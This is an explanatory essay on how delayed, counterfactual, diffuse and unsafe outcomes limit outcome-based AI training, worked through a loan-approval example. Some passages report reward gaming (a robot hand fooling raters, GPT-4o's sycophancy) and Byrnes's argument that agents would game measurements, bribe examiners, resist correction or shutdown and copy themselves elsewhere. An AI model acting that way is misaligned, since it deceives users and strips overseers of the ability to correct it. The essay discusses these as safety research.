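# Delayed and never-observed consequences as limits on outcome-based feedback for AI

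## What feedback from outcomes is, and when the outcome is missing

Outcome-based feedback means training or correcting an AI system by the results its outputs produced. A chess program gets such feedback at the end of every game, and a program that writes software gets it when the software runs or crashes. The method works only if someone sees the result while there is still time to learn from it. Many tasks people want AI systems to do, such as forecasting the long-term effects of a vaccine or deciding who gets a loan, don't meet this condition. Some results arrive after training has ended. Others are never observed because nobody took the action that would have produced them, the effect is spread too thinly to measure, or letting them happen would be unsafe.

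### How a model learns from feedback

A model's behaviour at any moment amounts to a policy, a rule that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over several actions. A chess program maps the board to a move, and a chatbot maps the conversation so far to a reply. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The model acts, some procedure gives the action a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that highly rewarded actions become more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so. This cycle often repeats a great many times. Only the reward separates good actions from bad ones in this procedure, so what the model learns depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

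In some tasks, an AI system can observe the outcome of each attempt. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The checker accepts or rejects each attempt immediately and a failed proof hurts nobody, but few tasks provide feedback so quickly and safely.

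Where no such checker exists, developers usually fall back on human ratings. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break the standard method into three steps. First the model produces outputs and people evaluate them, often by picking the better of two. Next the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those evaluations. It gives each output $x$ a score $\hat r(x)$, and a common recipe for pairwise choices sets the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B at

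$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(A)-\hat r(B))}}$$

and adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices the raters made. In the last step the policy $\pi$ learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. It maximises the average of $\hat r(x)$ over its own outputs, usually with a penalty added, for instance one for drifting too far from the original model.

Casper and colleagues write a single piece of human feedback as $y = f(\mathcal{H}, x, \epsilon)$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the person, $x$ is the model's output and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The formula has no term for what the output went on to cause. Silver and Sutton call this kind of rating "prejudgement". For example, an expert might approve a health assistant's advice without waiting to see whether the patient sleeps better. They argue that prejudgement caps performance, since a model cannot discover a strategy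 its raters underrate, and they would rather base rewards on measured consequences such as heart rates and exam results. They also count human opinion as a consequence if it comes after the fact, as when someone judges a cake by eating it instead of reading the recipe. Their proposal is easiest to believe where the signal is quick and local. It is harder to believe for another of their examples, rewarding a scientific agent by observed carbon dioxide levels, because any one agent's suggestions would change those levels very slightly and after many years.

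Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A training algorithm that strongly optimizes a stand-in for what people want will produce behavior that scores well on the stand-in but isn't what people want.

Casper and colleagues recount a case in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using raters who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the object and the raters' viewpoint, which looked like grasping. In April 2025, OpenAI gave millions of users an updated version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company changed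 several things at once and said only that each may have played a part, so the clicks can't fully explain the sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, a sensible aim that requires feedback much harder to collect than clicks.

### What an outcome must satisfy

An outcome can serve as feedback only if it happens before training ends, it is recorded, the trainer can trace it to the output that caused it, and it is safe to let happen. A user's click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button meets all four conditions, since it arrives within seconds, leaves a record, applies to one reply, and endangers nobody.

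The most obvious obstacle to outcome-based feedback is delay. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research group that works on AI for reasoning, contrasts predicting consequences 30 minutes ahead with predicting them 30 years ahead. It describes gathering outcome data for long-range forecasting, policy and institutional planning as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Ought worries that AI will therefore improve fastest at tasks with quick results, such as keeping people watching videos, and lag at the tasks where good judgement matters most.

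A result can also occur on time but leave no evidence the learner can find. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), small language models served simulated customers who could not see whether their requests had been completed, because the results were stored in a database hidden from them. A model with 1.7 billion parameters that was trained on those customers' reactions learned to fail at the kinds of request it had practised. However, the experiment used only three runs per condition, and training on the true outcome also lowered the model's overall score, so the customers' inability to see the results explains at most part of the damage.

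Tracing a result to its cause gets harder as the gap between them grows. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, put AI models in charge of buying produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Customers who received short deliveries cut their later orders, and three weeks of deliveries 10% short reduced a customer's volume by two-thirds. The models could query the business's records every morning, but the sales log had no entry for shoppers who found an empty shelf, so some of the evidence was never recorded. Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. A closer audit of nine models covered 323 simulated quarters in which customers could react this way. In 69 of those quarters, the model wrote that its own short deliveries explained the falling orders, and in 12 of the 69 it also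 protected all its customers within three mornings.

Those counts make the models look somewhat worse than they were, because a model that protected its customers from the outset had no falling orders to explain (two of the strongest had protected nearly everyone by day 14). But the audit suggests that, once a result is recorded, someone or something still has to connect it with a decision made weeks before and then act on the connection.

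Safety limits even experiments that would be easy to run. A court could grant bail at random to learn which defendants reoffend, but *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) mentions this as an ethically doubtful form of exploration.

### A lender as the running example

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve or refuse applications for three-year consumer loans. This is ordinary practice. Upstart, a lending marketplace, says in its investor material that it handles more than 90% of its loans with no human intervention.

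Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, give a simple mathematical version. An applicant with credit score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. The bank earns $u_+$ on a repaid loan and takes a loss $u_-$ (a negative number) on a default, so its expected return is

$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) + u_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

and a bank that cares only for profit lends wherever this is above zero. The borrower has a stake as well. Repayment raises the credit score by $c_+$ and default changes it by a negative amount $c_-$, which gives the expected change

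$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

In an invented example, the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, while a borrower's score rises by 1 after repayment and falls by 2 after default. The bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%, and the borrower at about 67%. Someone with a 75% chance of repaying would benefit on average from a loan that the bank has good reason to refuse. Anyone training the lending system on outcomes therefore has to decide whose outcome to use and then collect data on it.

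For an approved applicant, the outcome is delayed, meaning that people will see it, but only after training or the system's use has ended. A loan granted in March 2026 runs to March 2029, and by then the bank may well have replaced the model that granted it. A loan can also have delayed effects beyond repayment. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) gives the example of the applicant's savings rate or debt-to-income ratio two years after the lending decision.

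A bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, however long it waits, because there was no loan to repay. Whether the applicant would have repaid is a counterfactual outcome, the result an action would have had if someone had taken it. Valdrighi and colleagues include a cost rule for this situation that assigns every refusal a cost of zero. The rule therefore treats refusing someone who would have defaulted the same as refusing someone who would have repaid.

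Then there is the town where the applicants live. Over ten years, thousands of approvals and refusals help decide which shops open and how much debt households carry, and none of this shows in any single loan file. An effect spread over so many people or so much time that no one case reveals it is a diffuse effect. Liu and colleagues express the change in a group's average credit score as

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

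where $\pi(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau(x)$ the fraction of those people who get loans. The sum is easy to compute if one already knows $\Delta(x)$, and Liu and colleagues assume that one does. They also confine the analysis to a single period, on the ground that over longer stretches the wider economy might swamp the effect of lending. When a factory closes, nobody can read the bank's contribution off the town's accounts.

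Valdrighi and colleagues show, in a mathematical model of lending, that a lender who counts both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals can see its losses fall after deployment because applicants have become less creditworthy. The bank would then record harm to the town as an improvement in the deployed model.

The fourth case covers results that people could observe but should not bring about. A bank could learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid by approving everyone for a year. But many would default, which, as Liu and colleagues note, leaves the borrowers themselves worse off. The objection gets stronger as the potential harm grows, and it rules out letting an AI system cause a catastrophe in order to train it on the result.

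### What can be checked, and what can only be inferred

Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher whose 2017 work with colleagues popularised training from human feedback. He has proposed a distinction that sorts these cases by what a trainer can get out of a model that may have more information than its answers include.

The trainer can check some information directly. For example, if a model predicts what Alice will say next, the trainer can wait and hear what she says. Christiano treats checkability as a matter of degree, and his working test is whether anyone can check the claim even once during training.

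Other information comes by transfer, which happens when the simplest model that correctly answers the checkable questions also correctly answers some question that nobody checked. For example, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later explanation of the idea, gives the example of testing a long-term hurricane forecast by extrapolating a trusted short-term weather forecaster.

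Christiano calls information accessible if one can get it by direct checks, by transfer, or by building on information obtained in those ways, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, what Alice will say is accessible, but what she is thinking probably is not, even though a good model of her speech may well represent her thoughts in some form. He draws the same contrast between the figures on a financial statement and how much money one really has, and between a cough and the state of the immune system. Asking the model directly does not solve the problem, because training on answers that nobody can check may only teach it to say whatever its trainer finds convincing.

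The bank can check whether a loan is repaid in three years, but the answer comes too late. It can test predictions on old loans whose results are in and hope that the skill transfers to new applicants in a different economy. Christiano doubts this sort of transfer, which he calls "kind of dicey", and says he does not know whether long-term predictions are accessible at all. Transfer might still work, because a simulation accurate enough to get tomorrow right might keep working when run for longer. But on the day the model makes a forecast, a trainer cannot distinguish one that has transferred correctly from one that has failed to. Transfer makes information accessible only if the answers are right, so the trainer may have accessible information and be unable to tell.

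The case of a refused applicant is harder to classify. Christiano allows that randomised experiments can check claims about what someone would do, at least probabilistically, but only under conditions an experimenter can create. The bank could approve a random few of the people it would normally refuse and learn how such people do on average. It still couldn't observe what any particular refused person would have done, so a model's estimate of that has to generalise from other people. Estimates of outcomes too dangerous to produce also have to generalise, because the only available checks come from milder situations.

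Diffuse effects are mostly inaccessible. Someone who could vary lending among many similar towns could check a claim about the average effect, but a bank with one town cannot. Christiano imagines a company that runs entirely on tests of easily measured quantities, and expects it to use up everything it cannot measure, from the quality of its code to the goodwill of its customers. The lender faces a small version of this problem even when loans are repaid on schedule, because it would record a loan as repaid whether or not the borrower had taken out a second, more expensive loan elsewhere to make the payments.

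The table sets the four kinds of missing outcome beside the substitutes that researchers have proposed or that a lender might try.

| Kind of missing outcome | Example | Why it is missing | What might stand in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed outcome | An approved borrower repays or defaults over three years | The result comes after training, or after the bank has retired the model | Short-run measures such as early missed payments; trained predictions; checks of a sample years later |
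| Counterfactual outcome | A refused applicant who might have repaid | There was no loan, so there is no repayment to record | Estimates from logged decisions; random approval of a few applicants |
| Diffuse effect | Thousands of decisions change a town's debt and wealth | No single file shows the effect, and other causes swamp it | Comparisons across many towns; simulated consequences |
| Result unsafe to bring about | Approving everybody to find out who defaults | Seeing the result means causing the harm | Supervision of the model's reasoning; training for immediate approval |

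## Outcomes that arrive after training ends

If the bank keeps perfect records, it will know in March 2029 which of its March 2026 borrowers repaid. By then it will have had few chances to correct its mistakes, and most of its newer loans will still be running. It will also have to work out which of its decisions produced each result, and what it learns may be out of date.

### Fewer rounds of learning

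A system that learns from each result before acting again can complete up to 8,760 cycles a year if results take an hour, and four if they take 90 days. With a three-year loan, a bank completes one cycle every three years.

Extra data only partly makes up for the delay. A bank that grants 100 loans a day has 36,500 of them after a year, enough to fit a statistical model, but the same untested policy chose them all. If that policy gives too much weight to short, spotless credit histories, a larger batch of loans repeats the mistake more times. The bank discovers the mistake at the end of the first three-year cycle and needs a second cycle to learn whether its correction worked. It can shorten the first wait by training on loans from 2022 as though their results were still unknown. This gives it a better starting policy, but testing the correction still takes three years.

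### Unfinished cases

A bank might label its March loans in September, when a few borrowers have defaulted and the rest have paid on time so far. If it records the rest as good loans, it will mislabel the ones that default later, in month 20 for example. A model trained on those labels would learn that default is rarer than it is, and the newest loans would look safest because they have had the least time to default.

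Online advertisers have the same problem on a shorter timescale when they try to predict conversions, which are purchases or other actions that users take after seeing or clicking an advertisement. The gap between click and conversion ranges from a few milliseconds to months, according to *Display advertising* (2017). *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, about 59% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread over the following weeks. Labelling every click after one day would therefore mislabel about 41% of conversions, while waiting 30 days for correct labels would mean predicting today's behaviour with a model a month out of date.

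Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed estimating the chance of a conversion and its waiting time together. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a case with features $x$ ever converts. Among cases that do convert, let the waiting time follow an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda(x)$, so that the average wait is $1/\lambda(x)$. A case that converted after a delay $d$ then has likelihood

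$$p(x)\,\lambda(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x)d}$$

and a case that has not converted after a time $t$ has likelihood

$$1-p(x)+p(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x)t}$$

The second formula adds the probability that the case will never convert, $1-p(x)$, to the probability that it will convert but hasn't yet. Training adjusts $p$ and $\lambda$ to maximize the probability of the whole record, including both converted and unconverted cases. In effect, an old unconverted case counts as a real negative, while a recent one has very little effect on training. Chapelle reports that the method worked on real traffic logs.

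A lender has to wait to learn whether a borrower will default. In an invented example, a type of borrower has a 10% chance of ever defaulting, and those who default do so after a year on average. By Bayes' rule, a borrower who has paid on time for six months still has a 6.3% chance of defaulting. After 30 months of on-time payments, the chance is 0.9%. The bank can use both loans in training straight away if it treats the older one as much stronger evidence of repayment.

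Early data often can't show whether an event is rare or just slow to happen. Suppose 2% of a new kind of loan default in the first six months. That fits a group in which 5% will eventually default, after about a year on average. It fits nearly as well a group in which 10% will default, after about 27 months on average. By the end of a three-year term, the first group would have lost 4.8% of its loans and the second 7.4%. Early on, the groups differ only in how quickly monthly defaults tail off, and using that difference to tell them apart requires delays to follow the assumed exponential curve. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) warns that they often don't in advertising, where delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often match no standard family of curves and change over time.

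A bank can make good use of unfinished loans if it has many completed ones of the same kind, because it then knows roughly how long defaults take. For a new product, it has to guess the timing.

### Dividing one result among many steps

Approving the loan was only the bank's first decision. Over the next 30 months it may have sent reminders, raised the interest rate and refused a payment holiday. If the borrower then defaults, the bank needs to know which of its decisions contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

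The simplest way to assign credit for a result is to give every step the full reward or penalty. This is correct on average, because steps that tend to precede bad results receive more penalties over many cases, but it is noisy. Suppose a result is the sum of the effects of $N$ independent decisions, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The other decisions then add noise with variance $(N-1)\sigma^2$ to each observation of one decision's effect. The number of finished cases needed grows roughly in proportion to $N$, so an agent that takes ten times as many steps needs about ten times as many results.

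Many algorithms reduce the noise by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for each step between the action and the reward. With a daily step and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 90 days away keeps about 40% of its weight. A reward three years away keeps less than 0.002%, so whether the loan is ever repaid would have almost no effect on what the algorithm learns.

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, lets a learner update before the final result arrives. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how well things will turn out from each situation $s$. After moving to a new situation $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, it applies

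$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Say the bank puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 90%, and in month four the borrower misses a payment. If 60% of borrowers in that position go on to repay, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting the estimate for similar applicants falls to 87%, more than two years before the loan ends. Silver and Sutton credit the method with breakthroughs such as superhuman backgammon. A backgammon game ends quickly, though, and a program can play enormous numbers of them, so finished games keep correcting the estimates. If the bank's 60% is wrong, the error spreads back into its approvals and nothing exposes it until the loans mature.

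The same difficulty appears in language-model agents, which may take hundreds of steps on a single task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on such agents and found that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have mostly responded by creating feedback for individual steps. Chen and colleagues point out a risk in this. If the signals used to train an agent and the signals used to evaluate it rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, both can be wrong together. (One annotator sorted the papers, largely by rule, so the survey is better evidence for this broad pattern than for exact proportions.)

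Long tasks and long delays are different problems. A coding agent may take a thousand steps and get its result within the hour, while a lender approves a loan in one step and waits three years for the outcome. Personal advice involves both problems. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that chatbot providers rarely find out whether a conversation improved someone's life, so they train on plentiful signals such as engagement. They want providers to offer an optional mode that tracks regret and progress towards the user's goals over days, weeks or longer. That would supply some of the missing results, but providers would still have to work out how much each earlier conversation contributed to a decision the user regrets.

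### Results about an older model

Even a complete, correctly attributed result depends on the model that acted, the people it acted on and the economy at the time. A loan default during a recession may therefore be little help in judging loans made afterward.

The model is often the first of these to change. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published how long each leading model had stayed at the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language models' abilities. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The table compares some typical delays with that median.

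| Outcome | Delay | Full learning cycles per year | Median leads that pass during one delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hourly measurement | 1 hour | 8,760 | far below 1 |
| The last purchases after an advertisement | 30 days | 12 | 0.6 |
| A customer's behaviour after a quarter | 90 days | 4 | 1.8 |
| A borrower's savings two years after the decision | 2 years | 0.5 | 15 |
| Repayment of a three-year loan | 3 years | 0.33 | 22 |
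| An exam after a five-year language course | 5 years | 0.2 | 37 |

The comparison overstates the problem somewhat. A model can stay in service after losing first place, and a bank's scoring model isn't ranked on Epoch's index. A developer can also train a new model on results from an old one, provided it accounts for how the new model would have acted differently. But even GPT-4's unusual year in first place was a third of the length of the loan. Anyone building on the leading model should expect results about its long-term effects to arrive after its successors are in use.

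### What the theory of delayed feedback promises

Theorists study these drawbacks in a simplified setting called a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A learner chooses repeatedly among $K$ options and sees only the loss from the one it chose. Its regret is its total loss over $T$ choices minus the loss it would have had by always choosing the single best option.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems and multiplies it in adversarial ones. In a stochastic problem each option's losses come from a fixed probability distribution. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best known bound for this case, leaving out constant factors, as

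$$\sum_{\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} + K\,\sigma_{\max}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is on average than the best option, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest number of choices still awaiting results at any time. The first term is the loss from having to find the best option, even with instant feedback. The second is the loss from the delay, and it does not contain $T$. A bank granting 100 three-year loans a day always has about 109,500 unresolved. If it is choosing between two lending policies, the delay leads to something on the order of twice that many bad decisions, whether the bank lends for ten years or a hundred.

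This is reassuring only if conditions don't change. In the stochastic setting, a result from three years ago is as informative as one from yesterday because both come from the same distribution. The bank acts without feedback at first, but after that the three-year delay does no further harm.

In an adversarial problem, the theorist assumes nothing about how losses arise, so the best option may keep changing. For a fixed delay of $d$ rounds, *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019) gives the optimal worst-case regret as being of order $\sqrt{T(1+d)}$, in a version where the learner eventually sees how every option did. One way to reach it is to run $d+1$ separate copies of an ordinary algorithm and let them take turns. Each copy then sees its last result before it has to choose again. Each plays $T/(d+1)$ rounds with regret of order $\sqrt{T/(d+1)}$, and together they add up to

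$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}} = \sqrt{T(1+d)}$$

A delay of 99 rounds therefore makes regret ten times larger. For bandits, where the learner sees only the outcome of the option it chose, the optimal bound over $T$ rounds with $K$ options is of order $\sqrt{TK}+\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. The delay term is separate, but it keeps growing as long as the learner keeps making decisions.

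Real lending falls between the two settings because the economy changes over time, but not adversarially. Neither bound covers changes to the options themselves. Each new scoring model is an option with no results of its own, so the losses from delayed feedback start over. A bank that replaces its model every 18 months never sees a full-term repayment under one model before switching to the next.

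### The case for waiting, and an objection

Silver and Sutton think AI systems should learn from long-delayed results anyway. In their "era of experience", an agent would act and learn continuously for months or years. It could take a step that brings no immediate benefit, or even a short-term loss, for a later gain. For example, an AI tutor might follow a student's progress in a language over years. The reward would be a mixture of measurements that the user's feedback gradually corrects. They add that the wait for real-world results, as in drug trials, may be a "natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself.

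An agent that keeps learning would become less outdated than one its developers freeze at release. Silver and Sutton also identify the problem of estimating value from unfinished sequences, but leave it to future research. Their main examples of success, AlphaProof and game-playing programs, learned from outcomes that arrived quickly, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an outcome takes five years.

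Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that such agents are coming but disputes that anybody knows how to make them safe. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that an agent can game a real-world measurement just as it can game a human rating. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for a user's score on a Spanish exam in five years could spend the time making money, then hire tutors or bribe the examiner.

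Silver and Sutton would answer that people can correct a bad reward before it does much harm. Byrnes replies that adjusting the mixture of measurements doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous. He adds that a sufficiently capable agent would plan to avoid correction, because being switched off or edited would interfere with whatever it was trying to do. Some actions, such as copying itself to another computer, would also make any later penalty useless. He expects that rewarding only the next hour's results would reduce the danger by giving up the long-range planning that made the proposal attractive.

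Byrnes's argument about gaming is easy to accept because it requires only a gap between the measurement and the goal. He also claims that such an agent would by default be indifferent to human life and hide that indifference. This claim concerns systems that did not exist when he wrote, and it rests on reasoning about algorithms rather than on experiments. He says it does not describe the language models of the time. In a reply to a reader, he said he expected companies to train out those models' flagrant lying and cheating because the necessary feedback was readily available.

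That concession matters for delayed outcomes. Silver and Sutton's safeguard depends on somebody noticing the harm while there is time to act, and a long delay can make it fail even if the agent never resists correction. The bank in the example would have granted 109,500 loans before its first one reached full term. Early missed payments would give some warning, if they predict the final losses well enough. For a language course with an exam every term, waiting for the result and adjusting seems reasonable, since a bad term does little harm and the next one can be better. For a loan portfolio, waiting is expensive, and where the harm is irreversible, the correction comes too late.

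The natural brake is also weaker than it sounds, because it slows only developers who wait for the delayed results. A company whose lead lasts seven weeks has a strong reason to train on whatever it can measure in that time.

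## Outcomes of actions that were not taken

Waiting eventually shows how the bank's approved loans turned out, but it adds nothing about the applicants the bank refused.

### One action, one result

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this obstacle the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Suppose a person $u$ can receive either of two treatments, $t$ or $c$. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the result under the first and $Y_c(u)$ the result under the second. The causal effect of $t$ relative to $c$ is

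$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

and nobody can observe both terms for the same person. Holland's example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The test at the end of the year produces one score, and the other never exists.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that two moments or two objects are alike. For example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure the room would otherwise have stayed dark, but would feel less sure if the light had been flickering all evening. The other is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual. The average of $Y_t - Y_c$ equals the average of $Y_t$ minus the average of $Y_c$, so the two averages can be estimated from different people. According to Holland, both ways rest on assumptions that usually cannot be tested.

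In several areas where AI systems have learned well from outcomes, they can try different actions from almost the same starting point. A chess program can go back to a position and play another move, and a coding agent can restore the files and try another fix. A lender can't go back to before a loan decision to see how the applicant would have fared under the other choice.

Every applicant has an outcome that the bank never observes. The bank sees whether approved borrowers repay, but not how they would have fared without the loan. A bank that cares only about profit can ignore the missing outcome for approved borrowers, and the rest of this example leaves it out.

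### When the decision determines the record

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named the situation in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone records. In its main example, bail, a judge either releases a defendant before trial or keeps the defendant in jail, and only a released defendant can miss a court date. Anyone who trains a model on released defendants and then uses it to make predictions about jailed ones is applying it to people judges thought were riskier.

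The paper's remedy, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict judge releases 80. The court knows what happened to all 90. A model ranks those 90 by risk, and the researchers remove the ten riskiest as if the model had jailed them. They can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom the strict judge released. The comparison needs no missing outcomes, because the model only jails people whom the lenient judge released.

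Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Contraction requires cases to be randomly assigned to judges, since otherwise the lenient judge may have had easier cases. It also can't evaluate a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the assigned decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the decision and affects the outcome only through that decision. This allows a formal analysis of what the data can establish.

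Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to New York City data covering 758,027 pretrial decisions. They found that stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime (which for them includes missed court dates) by jailing 48.2% as many additional defendants, if they had chosen those defendants by the model's predicted risk. They also estimated what would happen if the model ranked every defendant from scratch, which is harder to estimate because the model would release some people whom judges had jailed. At the judges' own jailing rate, they estimated that crime would fall by 14.4% to 24.7%. The lower figure is close to a worst case, since it in effect assumes that every jailed defendant would have offended.

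A judge who seems to predict badly may have information missing from the data, or may care about something besides missed court dates, as a report from the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) points out. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, allowed for both possibilities in the same New York data by looking for decisions that no consistent preferences combined with accurate predictions could explain. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his finding that at least 32% of the judges made such decisions, though his later published version puts the figure at 20% or more. This is a weaker claim than saying a model beats the judges overall, but it allows for judges having other information or goals.

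A decision may be more than a yes or no. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that in bail decisions, a judge often sets an amount of money, and a defendant who can't raise it may stay in jail. The record of who was released therefore depends on wealth as well as the judge's opinion. A bank that offers different interest rates has a similar problem, because some applicants turn its offers down.

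### How much the bank's records can establish

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the bank approves 600, and 540 of the 600 repay. What share of all 1,000 would have repaid if everyone had received a loan? Let $q$ be the unknown repayment rate among the 400 refused applicants. The overall rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times q = 0.54 + 0.4\,q$$

Since $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 54% and 94%. The range is 40 points wide because the bank refused 40% of its applicants. It would be just as wide with a million applicants and 600,000 approvals, or after another decade of lending under the same policy. Uncertainty about a delayed outcome, unlike a counterfactual one, shrinks with every month of repayments.

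The bank can narrow the range by making an assumption, for example that refused applicants are no more likely to repay than approved ones. Then $q$ is at most 0.9 and the overall rate is at most 90%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) generalises this approach by limiting how much the two groups' outcomes may differ.

Stronger assumptions make it possible to estimate a single number. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two. "Missing at random" means that applicants the bank refused would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details. "Strict overlap" means that every type of applicant had a real chance of approval. Most methods that reweight past decisions, including doubly robust estimators, need both assumptions.

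Suppose 500 of the applicants had long credit histories and 500 had short ones. The bank approved 450 applicants with long histories, of whom 94% repaid, and 150 with short histories, of whom 78% repaid. Applying each group's rate to its refused applicants adds 47 and 273 expected repayments to the 540 on record, for an overall repayment rate of 86%.

That figure is too high if loan officers turned down the riskier short-history applicants after phone calls that nobody recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation* warns that ignoring such private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. Nobody could detect the error from the records, because they would be the same whether or not the officers learned anything from the calls.

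Overlap can also fail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of an offender whom the law makes ineligible for bail. No released defendant resembles that person, so there are no similar cases to reweight. The paper proposes using the experts' agreement instead, assuming that the bad outcome would have happened in the kinds of case they consistently reject. If the bank's officers had agreed on all 400 refusals, this would put the overall rate at 54%, the bottom of the range. The method is only as good as the experts' shared judgement, since officers who all distrust the same neighbourhood for no good reason would also agree consistently.

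Differences in leniency between officers help here too. Suppose the bank assigns applications to officers at random, and its most lenient officer approves 80%, of whom 86% repay. Her applicants are representative of all applicants, so the repayment rate across all applicants, had all been approved, must lie between about 69% and 89%, leaving aside sampling error. That halves the width of the range, but it requires an officer who approves many loans her colleagues would refuse.

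Asking a large predictive model for the missing result doesn't solve the problem. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat language models as predictors of what someone would observe under a given condition. They point out that the condition is also evidence about the past. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. Similarly, a model given a refused applicant's file, altered to show an approval, may infer that an officer saw something reassuring. It would then predict the behavior of approved applicants rather than refused ones.

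### Approving some applicants at random

The bank could instead approve 40 of the 400 refused applicants at random. If 24 of them repay, $q$ is about 60% and the overall rate is about 78%, give or take six points for chance. Because the 40 are chosen at random, this estimate requires no assumption about the officers' private information. If the true overall rate is near 78%, the 86% estimate was too high and the officers probably did have private information.

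Under the invented terms used earlier, the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. The 40 trial loans lose 40 in total, compared with a profit of 300 on the 600 ordinary loans, and 16 people default on loans they would not otherwise have had. The bank could lose less money by restricting the lottery to applicants it only just refused, but it would then learn nothing about the rest. Random approval would let the bank observe outcomes it would otherwise never see, but it would still have to wait three years for them.

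Without some approvals of this kind, the bank cannot discover that it is too pessimistic about a type of applicant, because it refuses them all and sees no results. It does find out when it is too optimistic, because it lends and loses money. IBM Research (2021) worked out the best policy for a simplified lender whose applicants are all alike. The lender should approve applicants if the success rate so far exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of approvals. Early on, lending is worthwhile even at a poor expected return because each result improves later decisions. As results accumulate, there is less to learn and the lender can be stricter.

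### Comparing two ways of deciding

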